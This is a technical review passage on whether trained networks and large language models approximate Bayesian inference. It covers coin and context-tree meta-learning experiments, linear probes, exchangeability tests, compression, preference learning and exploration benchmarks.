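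The Bayesian coin predictor's state consists of two counts, while the LSTM's consists of 64 numbers. The experimenters first reduced the LSTM's state to its main directions of variation, keeping the same number of dimensions as the Bayesian state. They then trained a small network on 500 episodes to translate between the two kinds of state, and tested it on another 500. They measured the error in both the translated states and the resulting outputs.

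Translating from the LSTM to the Bayesian predictor worked well on both measures. Translating in the opposite direction sometimes gave noticeably wrong outputs. According to the paper, this is probably because the LSTM remembers more than it needs to, such as the order of the tosses. One state of the Bayesian predictor may then correspond to several states of the LSTM, and no function can translate one state into several.

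The successful translation is limited evidence about what training does, because on many tasks it was about as accurate for untrained networks as for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a recurrent network with random weights gives nearly every input history a distinct memory state, from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. Training did not produce the reduction to a few directions either, since those directions captured 93 to 98 per cent of the variation before training and 88 to 97 per cent after it.

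The counts could also be recovered from the memory of untrained networks, but those networks didn't produce the right outputs. If a network's outputs match the Bayesian ones and the counts can be recovered from its memory, then translating its states into counts must preserve the outputs. Success in this direction therefore adds no evidence beyond the match in outputs and a property that untrained networks already have. The opposite direction is a more demanding test because it involves writing a translated state into the LSTM and checking its outputs. The results were mixed, though part of the error may have arisen because the experimenters set the LSTM's remaining directions to their average values.

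### Sources that change without warning

An exact Bayesian can predict a coin with a fixed bias from just the counts of heads and tails. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) made prediction harder by swapping the coin at unannounced moments. Each sequence had 256 tosses, and each new coin had a bias drawn from Beta(0.5, 0.5). An exact Bayesian then has to consider all 2^255 possible placements of the swaps, though for some priors an algorithm can combine them without listing them.

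Under one such prior, Partition Tree Weighting (PTW), the coin is swapped at the midpoint of the sequence with probability one half. If it is, each half has a swap at its own midpoint with probability one half, and so on. When a sequence of eight tosses starts with three heads, the exact predictor gives heads a probability of 0.84 on the fourth toss. If that toss is also heads, the probability for the fifth drops to 0.74, because a new coin is most likely at the midpoint. The posterior probability of a swap there is 0.40, and heads has a probability of 0.9 with the old coin and 0.5 with a new one, so the prediction is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.74.

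Another prior, called LIN, allows a swap after any toss. The probability of a swap is 1/2 after a coin's first toss, 1/4 after its second and 1/6 after its third, so a coin that has lasted a long time will probably stay a while longer.

Genewein and colleagues measured regret against an oracle given every swap and bias, so even the exact algorithm has some regret. Under PTW, a sequence with a single swap at the midpoint has a prior probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so not knowing where the swaps are adds at most 3 bits of regret over the whole sequence. Learning the two biases adds a few more bits.

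The experiments tested plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added stack memory, and transformers, each from ten random starting points. On LIN data, every network from every starting point matched the exact algorithm almost perfectly. On PTW data, the best run of each type came close to optimal, though the plain recurrent network's error was slightly larger. The median runs showed that some types trained more reliably than others. When the coin changed at regular intervals, the networks learned the interval and did as well as a predictor given the times of the changes.

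The networks also reproduced the weaknesses of the priors they were trained on. Genewein and colleagues tested them on sequences in which the time between swaps was uniformly random, which matches neither prior. The LIN-trained networks did about as well as the exact LIN algorithm. The PTW-trained networks did slightly better than exact PTW, and those that had matched PTW most closely on its own data did worst on the new sequences. Imperfect training was a small advantage here because exact PTW is optimal only for its own prior.

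The experiments covered only heads-and-tails sequences and four patterns of swaps. Genewein and colleagues expect similar results for more complex sources but call this speculative, because there is rarely an exact algorithm to compare against.

### Sources that depend on the recent past

In "Learning Universal Predictors", Grau-Moya and colleagues tested predictors on a larger family of sources, in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of previous ones. For example, a source might print 1 with probability 0.9 after a 0, 0.2 after 01, and 0.5 after 11. A tree can represent these rules, with one leaf for each recent history that matters and a probability at each leaf. The predictor is given neither the tree nor the probabilities.

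To generate a tree, the experimenters start with a single leaf. Each leaf either stays as it is or splits into two, with equal probability, up to a depth of 24. So half of the trees never split and behave like ordinary coins, although the mean number of leaves is 13. The Context Tree Weighting (CTW) algorithm computes the exact Bayesian prediction for this prior by averaging over all the trees.

Training used 64 million sequences of 256 symbols, and the test used 6,000 new ones. Larger networks had lower regret. The largest transformer, with six layers, matched CTW, and its predictions overlapped with CTW's even on individual sequences. The largest LSTM came close to the optimum. Plain recurrent networks and networks with an added memory tape did worst. A breakdown by tree depth showed no pattern of failure on complicated trees, which the many simple coins could have hidden in the average.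 The networks did have more trouble with histories of medium length.

In the same paper, Grau-Moya and colleagues then trained networks on data for which nobody can compute the exact answer. They generated the data by sampling random programs in a language with seven instructions and running each for up to 1,000 steps. Their benchmark was a bound on the loss of Solomonoff induction, calculated from the prior probability of a shortened version of the program that produced each output.

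All the networks had a lower loss than this limit, even though they never saw the programs. But the limit accounts for only one program, and every other program that prints the same output lowers the exact predictor's loss further. That loss could be much lower than the limit, which is "rather loose" in the paper's words. The networks clearly learned many of the patterns, but the comparison can't establish how close they came to Solomonoff induction.

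Some of this learning carried over to other data. The transformers trained on program outputs were slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The LSTMs transferred best to the tree-based sources.

### What happens after the training range

A network may match the exact algorithm at every sequence length used in training and still diverge from it on longer sequences. All three groups of researchers tested whether this happens.

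| Experiment | Steps in training | Steps in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikulik and colleagues, LSTMs | 20 | 30 | In the example episodes, still close to the exact agent |
| Genewein and colleagues, several types | 256 | Up to 4,096 | All got worse; LSTMs held up best |
| Grau-Moya and colleagues, LSTMs | 256 | 1,024 | Got worse gradually |
| Grau-Moya and colleagues, transformers | 256 | 1,024 | Failed |
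| Exact CTW algorithm | None | 1,024 | Unaffected |

CTW applies the same rule at step 1,000 as at step 10, so extra length doesn't affect it. A transformer needs additional information about the order of its inputs, which Grau-Moya and colleagues supplied as a fixed pattern of numbers for each position. Training included no patterns for positions beyond 256. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* names this as the likely cause of the failure.

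Genewein and colleagues used transformers that encode the distance between symbols instead, which had worked best in their preliminary tests. These transformers also got worse beyond the training length. In an example sequence of 512 tosses, the transformer performed poorly from step 256 onwards, while the LSTM stayed close to the optimum.

Some of the errors on longer sequences could have been predicted from the training distribution, because the prior learned in training no longer fitted. Under PTW, a swap is most likely at the midpoint, which is step 128 for 256 tosses and step 256 for 512. In a 512-toss example with no swaps, an LSTM trained on 256 tosses lost most of its accuracy, relative to exact PTW, around steps 128 and 384. More generally, when a swap occurred at step 256, the networks gave it a lower probability than the correct algorithm for 512 tosses did.

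The transformers' collapse is different, because no prior over trees would have predicted it. It doesn't contradict the proof about log-loss, which doesn't cover inputs that never occur in training. But a developer who used CTW to forecast the transformer's outputs would have been right up to step 256 and badly wrong after it, and could not have foreseen the change from the earlier outputs.

### Training agents that are not Bayes-optimal

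Developers can also deliberately move a network away from Bayes-optimality by changing how they generate its experience. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Beyond Bayes-optimality* to produce agents that are sensitive to risk or ambiguity.

A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes only the average return, so it has no preference between a certain 0 and an equal chance of winning or losing 1. The paper's simplest risk-sensitive agent values an option at its average plus β times its variance. With β = −1, the gamble is worth 0 − 1 = −1, so the agent takes the certain 0.

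The developer produces such an agent by making the training environment respond as though it anticipated the agent's choices. If another agent helps risky plans succeed during training, the trained agent becomes risk-seeking. An opponent that makes risky plans fail more often makes it risk-averse instead. Suppose the opponent raises the chance of losing from 50 to 60 per cent whenever the agent chooses the gamble. The gamble then averages −0.2, which is worse than the certain 0 that the opponent cannot change, so the agent learns to refuse it. After deployment, with the opponent gone, the agent still turns down fair bets and even some slightly favourable ones.

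Ambiguity arises when the agent doesn't know the probabilities themselves. In the paper's example, a box contains ten blue marbles, and the agent doesn't know what a blue marble pays. A Bayes-optimal agent uses a single prior over the payoff. If it considers payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 equally likely, it values the box at 0. An ambiguity-averse agent keeps several priors and values each option using the prior that gives that option the lowest expected payoff. If blue marbles usually lose money under one of these priors, the agent prefers a certain 0 to the box.

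Grau-Moya and colleagues trained an agent to respond to ambiguity by letting it learn from an ensemble of other agents. Its members tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in new ones, and the agent learns from experience what to do when they disagree. The paper reports that its altered training procedures made agents sensitive to risk and ambiguity as intended.

These agents are still the product of optimisation. The risk-averse agent repeatedly makes the same mistake when compared with the Bayes-optimal policy for the deployed task. To predict that mistake, an observer would need to know about the opponent in training, which a description of the deployed task would leave out.

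### Looking for beliefs in the activations

Mikulik and colleagues compared internal states in recurrent networks, whose memory has to carry all the information they will use later. A transformer can access its whole context at each step, so it is less obvious that it would maintain a running belief state.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) investigated this using hidden Markov models. An observer who sees only the symbols such a model emits can assign a probability to each hidden state, and these probabilities together are called a belief state. With three hidden states, each belief state can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The observer updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after each symbol, which moves the point. For some hidden Markov models, the points reached by all possible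 sequences form a fractal, a pattern with structure at every scale.

The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of one such source, called Mess3. They recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to, at every position and for all inputs. Then they looked for a linear projection from these numbers to the exact belief states. The projected points closely resembled the predicted fractal, and the match was closer when the prediction loss was lower.

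A belief state may contain more than the next prediction requires. Suppose a source has two hidden states. Both produce heads half the time on the next toss, but after that one produces only heads and the other only tails. An observer's belief about the state doesn't affect the prediction for the next toss, which is 0.5 either way, but it determines the prediction for the toss after that. A recurrent network has to store this information immediately, whereas a transformer could work it out from the context when it needs it. Minimising log-loss therefore doesn't by itself require a transformer to represent the full belief at every position.

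### What a linear probe can establish

Researchers call a fitted projection of this kind a linear probe. A successful probe shows that a quantity can be read from the activations as a weighted sum with fixed weights. This is stronger evidence than the translators used by Mikulik and colleagues provided, because those were networks with three hidden layers that could do a good deal of calculation themselves, while a linear probe can use only information that is already in a nearly finished form.

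Even a linear probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons. With 64 activations and a constant term, it can generally fit any 65 data points exactly, so researchers have to test it on inputs not used to fit it. They should also try it on an untrained network, since networks with random weights may already preserve the input history. If the belief can be calculated from the next-symbol prediction, a probe may pick up little more than the network's own output. A better test is whether the probe can distinguish between beliefs that lead to the same next-symbol prediction.

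A probe also can't show whether any later layer uses the belief the probe finds. To test this, a researcher can alter the activations so that the probe gives a different belief, then check whether the network's predictions change as Bayes' rule requires. Writing translated states into the LSTM was an early version of this test.

Nor does a correct belief or estimate reveal how the network arrived at it. Suppose that a prompt contains examples of the form y = wx + noise, and the network must estimate w. The prior for w is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. If the examples are (1, 1) and (1, 2), the posterior mean is

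Σxy / (1 + Σx²) = 3/3 = 1.

Another method starts with w = 0 and repeatedly adds 0.2 × (3 − 3w) to it. This is gradient descent on the squared error plus a penalty for large w. The first three steps give 0.6, 0.84 and 0.936, and w approaches 1, which is the Bayesian answer, although the procedure doesn't use probabilities.

Trained transformers may do something similar. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites evidence from von Oswald, Akyürek and others that transformers can solve regression problems in their prompts by methods such as gradient descent. According to the review, Akyürek and colleagues found that the results approach Bayesian estimates as the networks grow. A transformer's answer can therefore be approximately Bayesian even if the transformer calculates it by gradient descent.

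### Does behaving like a Bayesian imply thinking like one?

Anyone looking for a Bayesian agent inside a network also needs some idea of what it would look like. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, picture a program of moderate size, made up of many small models that call one another. In their picture, a new observation changes only the few models it concerns, and someone choosing between two lunches compares only what the lunches would change. They think people too often imagine an agent that lists every possible world and adds up the value of each action across all of them.

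On this view, the agent's models mostly concern hidden variables, such as whether a friend is actually happy, and two agents may explain the same observations with different hidden variables. The agent may also store the results of earlier calculations to save time. If some of these results become outdated, its choices can become inconsistent, and its behaviour is then no longer strictly Bayesian. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as a picture of realistic agents and acknowledge that parts of it, such as how the updates work in large models, remain unsolved. The picture suggests that failing to find a list of hypotheses in a network doesn't show that the network isn't a Bayesian agent.

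Chess shows how hard it can be to infer a network's internal structure from its behaviour. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes a transformer that learned to predict a chess engine's evaluations of positions. It plays strongly without explicit search, even in positions it never saw in training. The engine gets its evaluations by looking ahead through possible moves, but according to the review, it is unclear how far the transformer does anything similar internally. In a different chess network, researchers examined the activations and found layers that represent future positions. The network's moves alone would not have shown whether it had such layers.

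There is also a mathematical argument that behaviour can imply some internal structure. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must have learned a model of its environment. The paper argues that the agent's activations must encode this model, because its policy is a function of them. It also provides an algorithm for recovering the model.

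A betting game shows how an agent's choices can reveal its model. Suppose a slot machine pays on 37 per cent of pulls and an agent knows it well. We offer the agent a choice between two bets on the next 100 pulls, "at most k payouts" and "more than k payouts". An agent that always picks the likelier bet chooses "more than k" up to k = 36 and "at most k" from k = 37. From these choices alone, we can infer that it treats the machine as paying about 37 per cent of the time. Even if the agent sometimes picked a bet half as likely to win as the other, we could still infer the percentage to within about three points.

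The assumption of generality is essential because the behaviour of an agent that has only ever had to achieve one goal may reveal very little about its environment. The three-entry table for the two-pull casino is optimal for its one task, but we can infer from it only that B had a prior probability of at least one third of being the good kind. The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, but the gambler can't observe what kind of machine B is. The later paper *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this restriction, as its title indicates.

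Even where the theorem applies, "contains a world model" means only that the agent's policy as a whole contains the information in such a model. A list of the agent's choices for each value of k in the betting game would reveal the machine's payout rate just as accurately as the agent does. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent consults an explicit model when it makes a particular choice or has learned a separate response for each kind of goal.

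## Tests on large language models and the agents built from them

The experiments with coins and context trees compared a network with an exact algorithm that used the same prior. Nobody can do this for a large language model. Its prior, if it has one, comes from a body of text that nobody has described as a list of tasks with probabilities, and later training changes the model further. Even with such a list, computing the posterior would take far too long. Researchers therefore look for properties that a Bayesian would have under many priors, or state the prior in the prompt. Sometimes they measure only results, such as the size of a compressed file or the score in a game.

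### A test that doesn't need the prior

Data are exchangeable if their order carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin. For such data, a Bayesian's expected next belief equals its current one, because a Bayesian who expected to be more confident later should already be more confident now. With the fair and bent coins, the probability of heads after three heads was 0.841. A fourth head would raise this to 0.865, and a tail would lower it to 0.715. The average, weighted by the Bayesian's own prediction, is 0.841 × 0.865 + 0.159 × 0.715 = 0.841. Statisticians call a sequence of beliefs with this property a martingale.

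Suppose a network also gives heads a probability of 0.841 after three heads, but then moves too far, to 0.95 after another head and 0.70 after a tail. Its expected next prediction is 0.91. If tosses were sampled from its predictions and added to its input, its probability of heads would rise on average, although these tosses contain no information about the coin. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call this an "introspective hallucination". They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the model fails the test, its prediction for a patient can depend on which other patients it filled in first.

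Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They put a series of observations in the prompt, had the model continue it many times, and checked the continuations for drift. To allow for sampling noise, they compared the drift with that of an exact Bayesian model. The choice of prior for the Bayesian model hardly matters. With 50 observed coin tosses, a uniform prior and one that strongly favours tails gave noise ranges that differed by about 0.0001.

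| Data | Observed, then generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50, then 25 | Mostly within the Bayesian range; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| Coin tosses | 50, then 100 | More frequent violations |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100, then 50 | Clear violations by every model shown except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diagnoses, in words | 80, then 40 | Violations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

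A model can pass this test without learning anything, for example by giving heads a probability of 0.7 before every toss. Falck and colleagues therefore also measured how fast the models' uncertainty about a coin's bias shrank with more tosses. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

The paper concludes that its results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The violations on long continuations are the weakest evidence, and those on shorter series are harder to dismiss, because small errors add up over many steps. Falck and colleagues point out that a model that goes wrong at 1 per cent of steps will go wrong at least once in 63 per cent of 100-step continuations.

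An exact Bayesian can also fail the test if its prior allows the source to change. In the coin-swapping experiments, the exact PTW predictor gives heads a probability of 0.84 after three heads in a sequence of eight, but its expected next belief is 0.71 because a new coin is likely at the midpoint. Text is full of sequences whose order matters, so a Bayesian mixture over text would also give some weight to changing sources. The violations are therefore evidence against the claim that these models treat the data as exchangeable, but the models may still approximate the mixture over their training text. Anyone who defends them this way should specify which changes the prior makes likely and check that the drift matches.

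*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* offers a different defence, arguing that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum of training, so the violations reflect an approximation gap in finite models. This is consistent with the proof, but unless someone measures the gap, it would be consistent with any result. *Everything Is Prediction* (2026), another review, says language models only partially pass the tests.

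### What order sensitivity costs

In the preprint *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that language models violate exchangeability and ask how much this increases log-loss. Suppose the exact probability of heads is 0.6, and a network gives 0.5 when it reads the tosses in one order and 0.7 in another. These errors add only about 0.03 bits to the expected log-loss per prediction. Averaging the network's predictions over the two orders would give 0.6 and remove the extra loss.

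The paper also proves that if the exact answer doesn't depend on order, then disagreement between orders sets a minimum for the average amortisation gap, whatever the exact answer is. In this example, the average gap must be at least about 0.014 bits. A researcher can therefore show that a gap exists without knowing the prior.

Chlon and colleagues compared language models with a standard Bayesian predictor on random sequences of two or four symbols. With 256 symbols in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was higher than the Bayesian predictor's by 0.020 bits per prediction on two-symbol sequences and 0.039 bits on four-symbol ones. For the 14B model, the differences were 0.011 and 0.022 bits. The figures include a small correction, which mixes 1 per cent of uniform guessing into the models' predictions.

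After 256 symbols, however, almost any sensible method gives similar predictions, so close agreement with the Bayesian predictor is weak evidence of Bayesian inference. Shorter prompts are more informative. After a single symbol from a four-symbol source, a rule that copies the observed frequencies gives that symbol a probability of 1. The models kept some probability for the unseen symbols, and their predictions were more than 3 bits closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the frequency rule. They weren't clearly closer to the Bayesian predictor than to the rule "add one to every count", but that rule is also Bayesian, with a different prior. So the experiment shows that the models allow for unseen symbols, but not which prior they use.

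The order effects come largely from how transformers encode position. Small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained without position information showed no order sensitivity beyond rounding error. In the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position count at each example cut the variation between orders by a factor of about 21, but slightly increased the loss. On a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. A model trained on text needs position information for many purposes, and some sensitivity to order carries over to data whose order is irrelevant.

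The effect of order sensitivity on loss varied widely across practical tasks, from negligible to substantial. On MMLU exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the examples reduced Qwen's loss by only 0.002 nats. When the prompt contained passages of evidence in arbitrary order, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen and 0.0098 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Compressing images with a text model

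Arithmetic coding can turn a predictor into a compressor. It encodes a symbol to which the predictor gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so the size of the compressed file is about the predictor's total log-loss. Delétang and colleagues used this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* to test language models on data unlike their training text. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on text, compressed image data to 48.0 per cent of its original size, against 61.7 per cent for the image format PNG, and audio to 21.0 per cent, against 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC.

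These figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, while the test data took up 1 GB. Counting the model's size would make Chinchilla a poor compressor for a single gigabyte, but wouldn't change how well it adapts to unfamiliar data with its weights fixed.

Chinchilla compresses the images to 48 per cent of their original size, or 3.84 bits for each 8-bit byte, so it must have found a great deal of structure in them. However, the loss on any source is the sum of the source's unpredictability, the exact Bayesian mixture's regret and the network's extra loss relative to that mixture, and the file size gives only the total. Nobody knows how well the exact mixture over Chinchilla's training text would compress the images. The network is nearly Bayesian if that mixture would compress them to 47 per cent, but far from it if the figure would be 20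 per cent.

Image bytes may also lie outside the support of the training text. In that case, the result is evidence of good generalisation, which the proof doesn't explain. Such generalisation seems to depend on model size or training data. The review describes networks of up to 20 million parameters, studied by Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues, that beat standard compressors even when the networks' own size was counted as part of the compressed size. They did so only on kinds of data included in their training. For example, a network trained on text and images did not compress audio well.

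### Learning a user's preferences

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built a task with a known prior. A simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The user likes or dislikes high values of each feature, strongly or weakly, or doesn't care. This gives 624 kinds of user, all equally common. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three new flights, then learns which one the user wanted. An exact Bayesian assistant recommends the right flight 58 per cent of the time after one round and 81 per cent after five.

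The language models did much worse. Gemma 2 9B scored 37 per cent after both the first and the fifth round, barely above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The best of the eight, Llama 3 70B, rose from 45 to 58 per cent. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did running 30 rounds instead of five.

An unsuitable prior explains part of this. With real people as users, the original models did well after a single round, probably because most people prefer cheaper flights, which matched the models' prior. But the models' main failure was in updating. A Bayesian with the wrong prior would correct it as evidence came in, but the original models didn't improve with human users either.

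Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on conversations between simulated users and an assistant, all about flights. In one version the assistant always knew the right answer, and in the other it was the Bayesian assistant, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's final accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Original | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian answers |
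|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37 | 61 | 76 |
| Hotels | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Web shopping | 54 | 61 | 73 |

After training on a Bayesian assistant's answers, Llama 3 8B improved from 38 to 75 per cent on the flight task, and Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 37 to 68 per cent. The improvement on shopping is notable because it is hard to write an exact Bayesian assistant for real products with long descriptions.

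The Gibbs argument implies that a model perfectly trained to predict users' choices would give each flight its exact Bayesian probability, so its top choice would be at least as accurate as the Bayesian assistant's. The lower scores after training on right answers must therefore come from the models falling far short of that optimum after training on 6,240 conversations. This is probably because, early in a conversation, the right answer depends heavily on preferences the assistant can't yet know, which makes it a noisy label. The Bayesian guess is a fixed function of the conversation, so it is easier to learn.

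A wrong recommendation can come from a wrong belief or from a failure to use a correct one. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original study, separates these causes in the Gemma models. It uses linear probes to estimate each model's beliefs about the user from its activations, then applies the exact decision rule to those beliefs.

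The model trained on Bayesian answers matched the Bayesian assistant 84 per cent of the time. Applying the exact rule to its decoded beliefs raised agreement only to 86 per cent, so its remaining errors came mostly from its beliefs. For the model trained on right answers, the exact rule raised agreement from 69 to 78 per cent, so its activations contained information that it didn't use in its recommendations.

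Tsvilodub and colleagues also inserted particular beliefs by altering the models' activations. They scored each model on how often its recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should. The model trained on Bayesian answers scored 77 per cent, and the other scored 52 per cent, close to chance. Inserting the first model's beliefs into the second raised its score only to 61 per cent, so the second model both lacked good beliefs and made poor use of the ones it received.

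### Computing the posterior in words or code

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested newer models on their ProteinWorld task, which has eight invented classes of protein and six invented experiments. The prompt gives the prior probability of each class and the distributions from which the experimental results are drawn. After each result, the model has to state the posterior.

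When the models had to answer immediately, all of them, including those released in 2026, put at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class by the end than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. When they could reason in text first, the newer models came very close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian's performance throughout.

A harder version had no formula for the posterior. Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but made up the results. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian benchmark.

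The prior was the same in every condition, so a different prior can't explain why the immediate answers were wrong. The models failed at the computation, and more computation with the same weights fixed this. The successful models wrote out Bayes' rule and applied it, rather than performing amortised inference. The results therefore support treating a model together with its reasoning and tools as a Bayesian when someone has specified the prior and the likelihoods, but they provide little evidence that next-word training alone turned the model into a Bayesian predictor.

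Filbry and colleagues also tested consistency in a guessing game about animals, for which no external prior exists. They asked the model how likely each answer was for each animal and checked whether its overall beliefs followed from those probabilities. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

Models often gave inconsistent probabilities when asked in separate conversations. If someone gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each for 1.10 in total and pay out only 1, which is called a Dutch book. The paper asked models for the probabilities of related future events in 30 scenarios. When it asked about each event in a new conversation, for almost every model and type of inconsistency, more than half of the answers allowed a Dutch book. Within one conversation, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini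 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Anyone modelling an AI system as a single agent with stable beliefs therefore needs to specify whether "the agent" is one conversation or all of them.

### Exploring, and acting on what the model knows

An agent with accurate beliefs can still choose poor actions. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (2023), a theoretical paper, assumes that a language model's predictions match the correct posterior and notes that the model would still need instructions to plan for long-term value.

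In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested exploration by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play slot machines with several arms, described in the prompt. In the harder setting, one arm paid 60 per cent of the time and the other four paid 40 per cent. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a summary of each arm's results prepared outside the model. A common failure was to abandon the best arm early and never return to it.

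A purely greedy player, which tries each arm once and then always pulls the one with the highest average payout, would often do the same. The best arm pays nothing on its first pull with probability 0.4, and at least one other arm pays on its first pull with probability 0.87. Both happen in about 35 per cent of games. The player then never returns to the best arm, because that arm's average is zero and the other arm's average always stays above zero.

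The summary gave GPT-4 no new information, so an exact Bayesian wouldn't have needed it. Its effect suggests that GPT-4 failed partly because it combined the raw results poorly, which is a shortfall in computation. The greedy choices, however, don't show that pretraining failed to converge, because a fully converged model would imitate writers rather than maximise payouts.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma 2 models often failed to act on their own calculations. They asked a model to calculate a score for each arm, including a bonus for uncertainty, and then pull the arm with the highest score. The model's reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. When it was correct, the model still chose the greedy arm in 58 per cent of cases and the arm with the highest score in only 21 per cent. Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning increased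 exploration and narrowed the gap between its calculations and its actions. This suggests that the original training objective was part of the problem, although the extra training may also have improved the model's calculations.

*BALROG* (2024), a benchmark by Paglieri and colleagues, showed a similar gap in video games. When asked, models correctly described rotten food in the game NetHack as dangerous, but they still ate it while playing. An unusual prior about food can't explain this, since the models gave the right answer. They may have failed to retrieve the fact during play, or imitated careless play. Putting the warning in the prompt just before the decision could help distinguish these explanations. If the model still ate the food, failed retrieval would not explain it.

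Ruoss and colleagues gave models up to 512 complete episodes of expert play in *LMAct* (2024), a benchmark that includes tic-tac-toe, chess and Atari games. The models rarely reached the expert's level, and additional demonstrations often had little effect. An unfavourable prior is unlikely to explain this. If each episode supplied just two bits of evidence for the expert's strategy, 512 episodes would offset prior odds of 2^1024 to one against it. Either the model's hypotheses didn't include the strategy or the model couldn't use the evidence.

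These scores come from models that developers have since replaced, so they don't show what current models can do. The ProteinWorld results are a more recent indication, since poor beliefs there lead to poor choices of experiment, and Gemma-4-31B with reasoning matched the Bayesian benchmark. But information is the only goal in ProteinWorld, so it doesn't test the trade-off in the slot machine problems, where a player has to give up reward to get information.

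Agents trained specifically to adapt can do so in more complicated settings. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes the Adaptive Agent, a large transformer trained by reinforcement learning on a vast range of tasks in a simulated 3D world. With its weights fixed, the agent adapts to new tasks within a few episodes, about as fast as people do. Nobody can calculate the Bayes-optimal policy for such a world, so we don't know how close the agent comes to it.

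### When "Bayesian under some prior" stops being testable

Some errors depend on both a model's prior and inaccuracies in its likelihoods. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped by the problem they are trained to solve* (2024) considers tasks such as decoding a simple cipher, where only one answer is possible. How common that answer is in ordinary text shouldn't matter, because every wrong answer has a likelihood of zero. But suppose a model estimates that the right answer is only 50 times as likely as a wrong one to have produced the coded text. If the wrong answer is 100 times as common in ordinary text, Bayes' rule makes it twice as probable as the right one. The prior determines which mistake the model makes, but the model would not make a mistake if its likelihoods were accurate.

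Researchers can separate such causes by changing one thing at a time. More evidence should reduce the effect of an unsuitable prior, as long as that prior gives the truth some weight. Rewriting the same information in a clearer form shouldn't change an exact Bayesian's answers, so if a model's answers improve a lot, this suggests that its computation was falling short. An improvement from more reasoning time suggests the same. If a larger model with more training on the same data moves away from the supposed Bayesian answer, that answer was probably based on the wrong prior. Researchers can separate beliefs from rewards by asking for probabilities as well as choices, since a model could choose an option because the payout is likely or because it is large.

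*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Bayesian models are useful even for systems that are only roughly Bayesian, because they can reveal a system's implicit prior and where it departs from Bayesian inference. This works only if the inferred prior also predicts answers it was not fitted to. Suppose a network gives heads a probability of 0.5 before any toss and 0.6 after one head. A Beta(2, 2) prior fits both answers and predicts 0.71 after three heads. If the network gives 0.75 instead, that prior is wrong, but a prior of 80 per cent fair coins, 10 per cent two-headed coins and 10 per cent two-tailed coins fits all three answers. This second prior can also be tested, because it predicts exactly 0.5 once both heads and tails have appeared.

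If the network lowered its probability of heads after seeing a head, no prior over coins with a fixed bias could explain it. Someone defending the claim that the network is Bayesian could switch to a prior over coins that change over time, and could keep adding hypotheses after every failed prediction. The prior could even contain a single hypothesis, that tosses occur with exactly the probabilities the network gives. Any network is perfectly Bayesian under a prior built this way. Actions can be explained just as easily, since Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors make almost any computable policy optimal, and a constant reward makes every policy optimal. A claim that allows such priors or rewards can't be wrong about any system, so it doesn't help predict what a particular system will do.

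## What studies of training show that the finished behaviour does not

The proof that the Bayesian mixture minimises log-loss covers only the finished network. As *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* acknowledges, it does not predict training dynamics, or how the network changes from step to step. Those dynamics determine where a run ends up if it stops short of the minimum, and which network the developer gets if several reach it.

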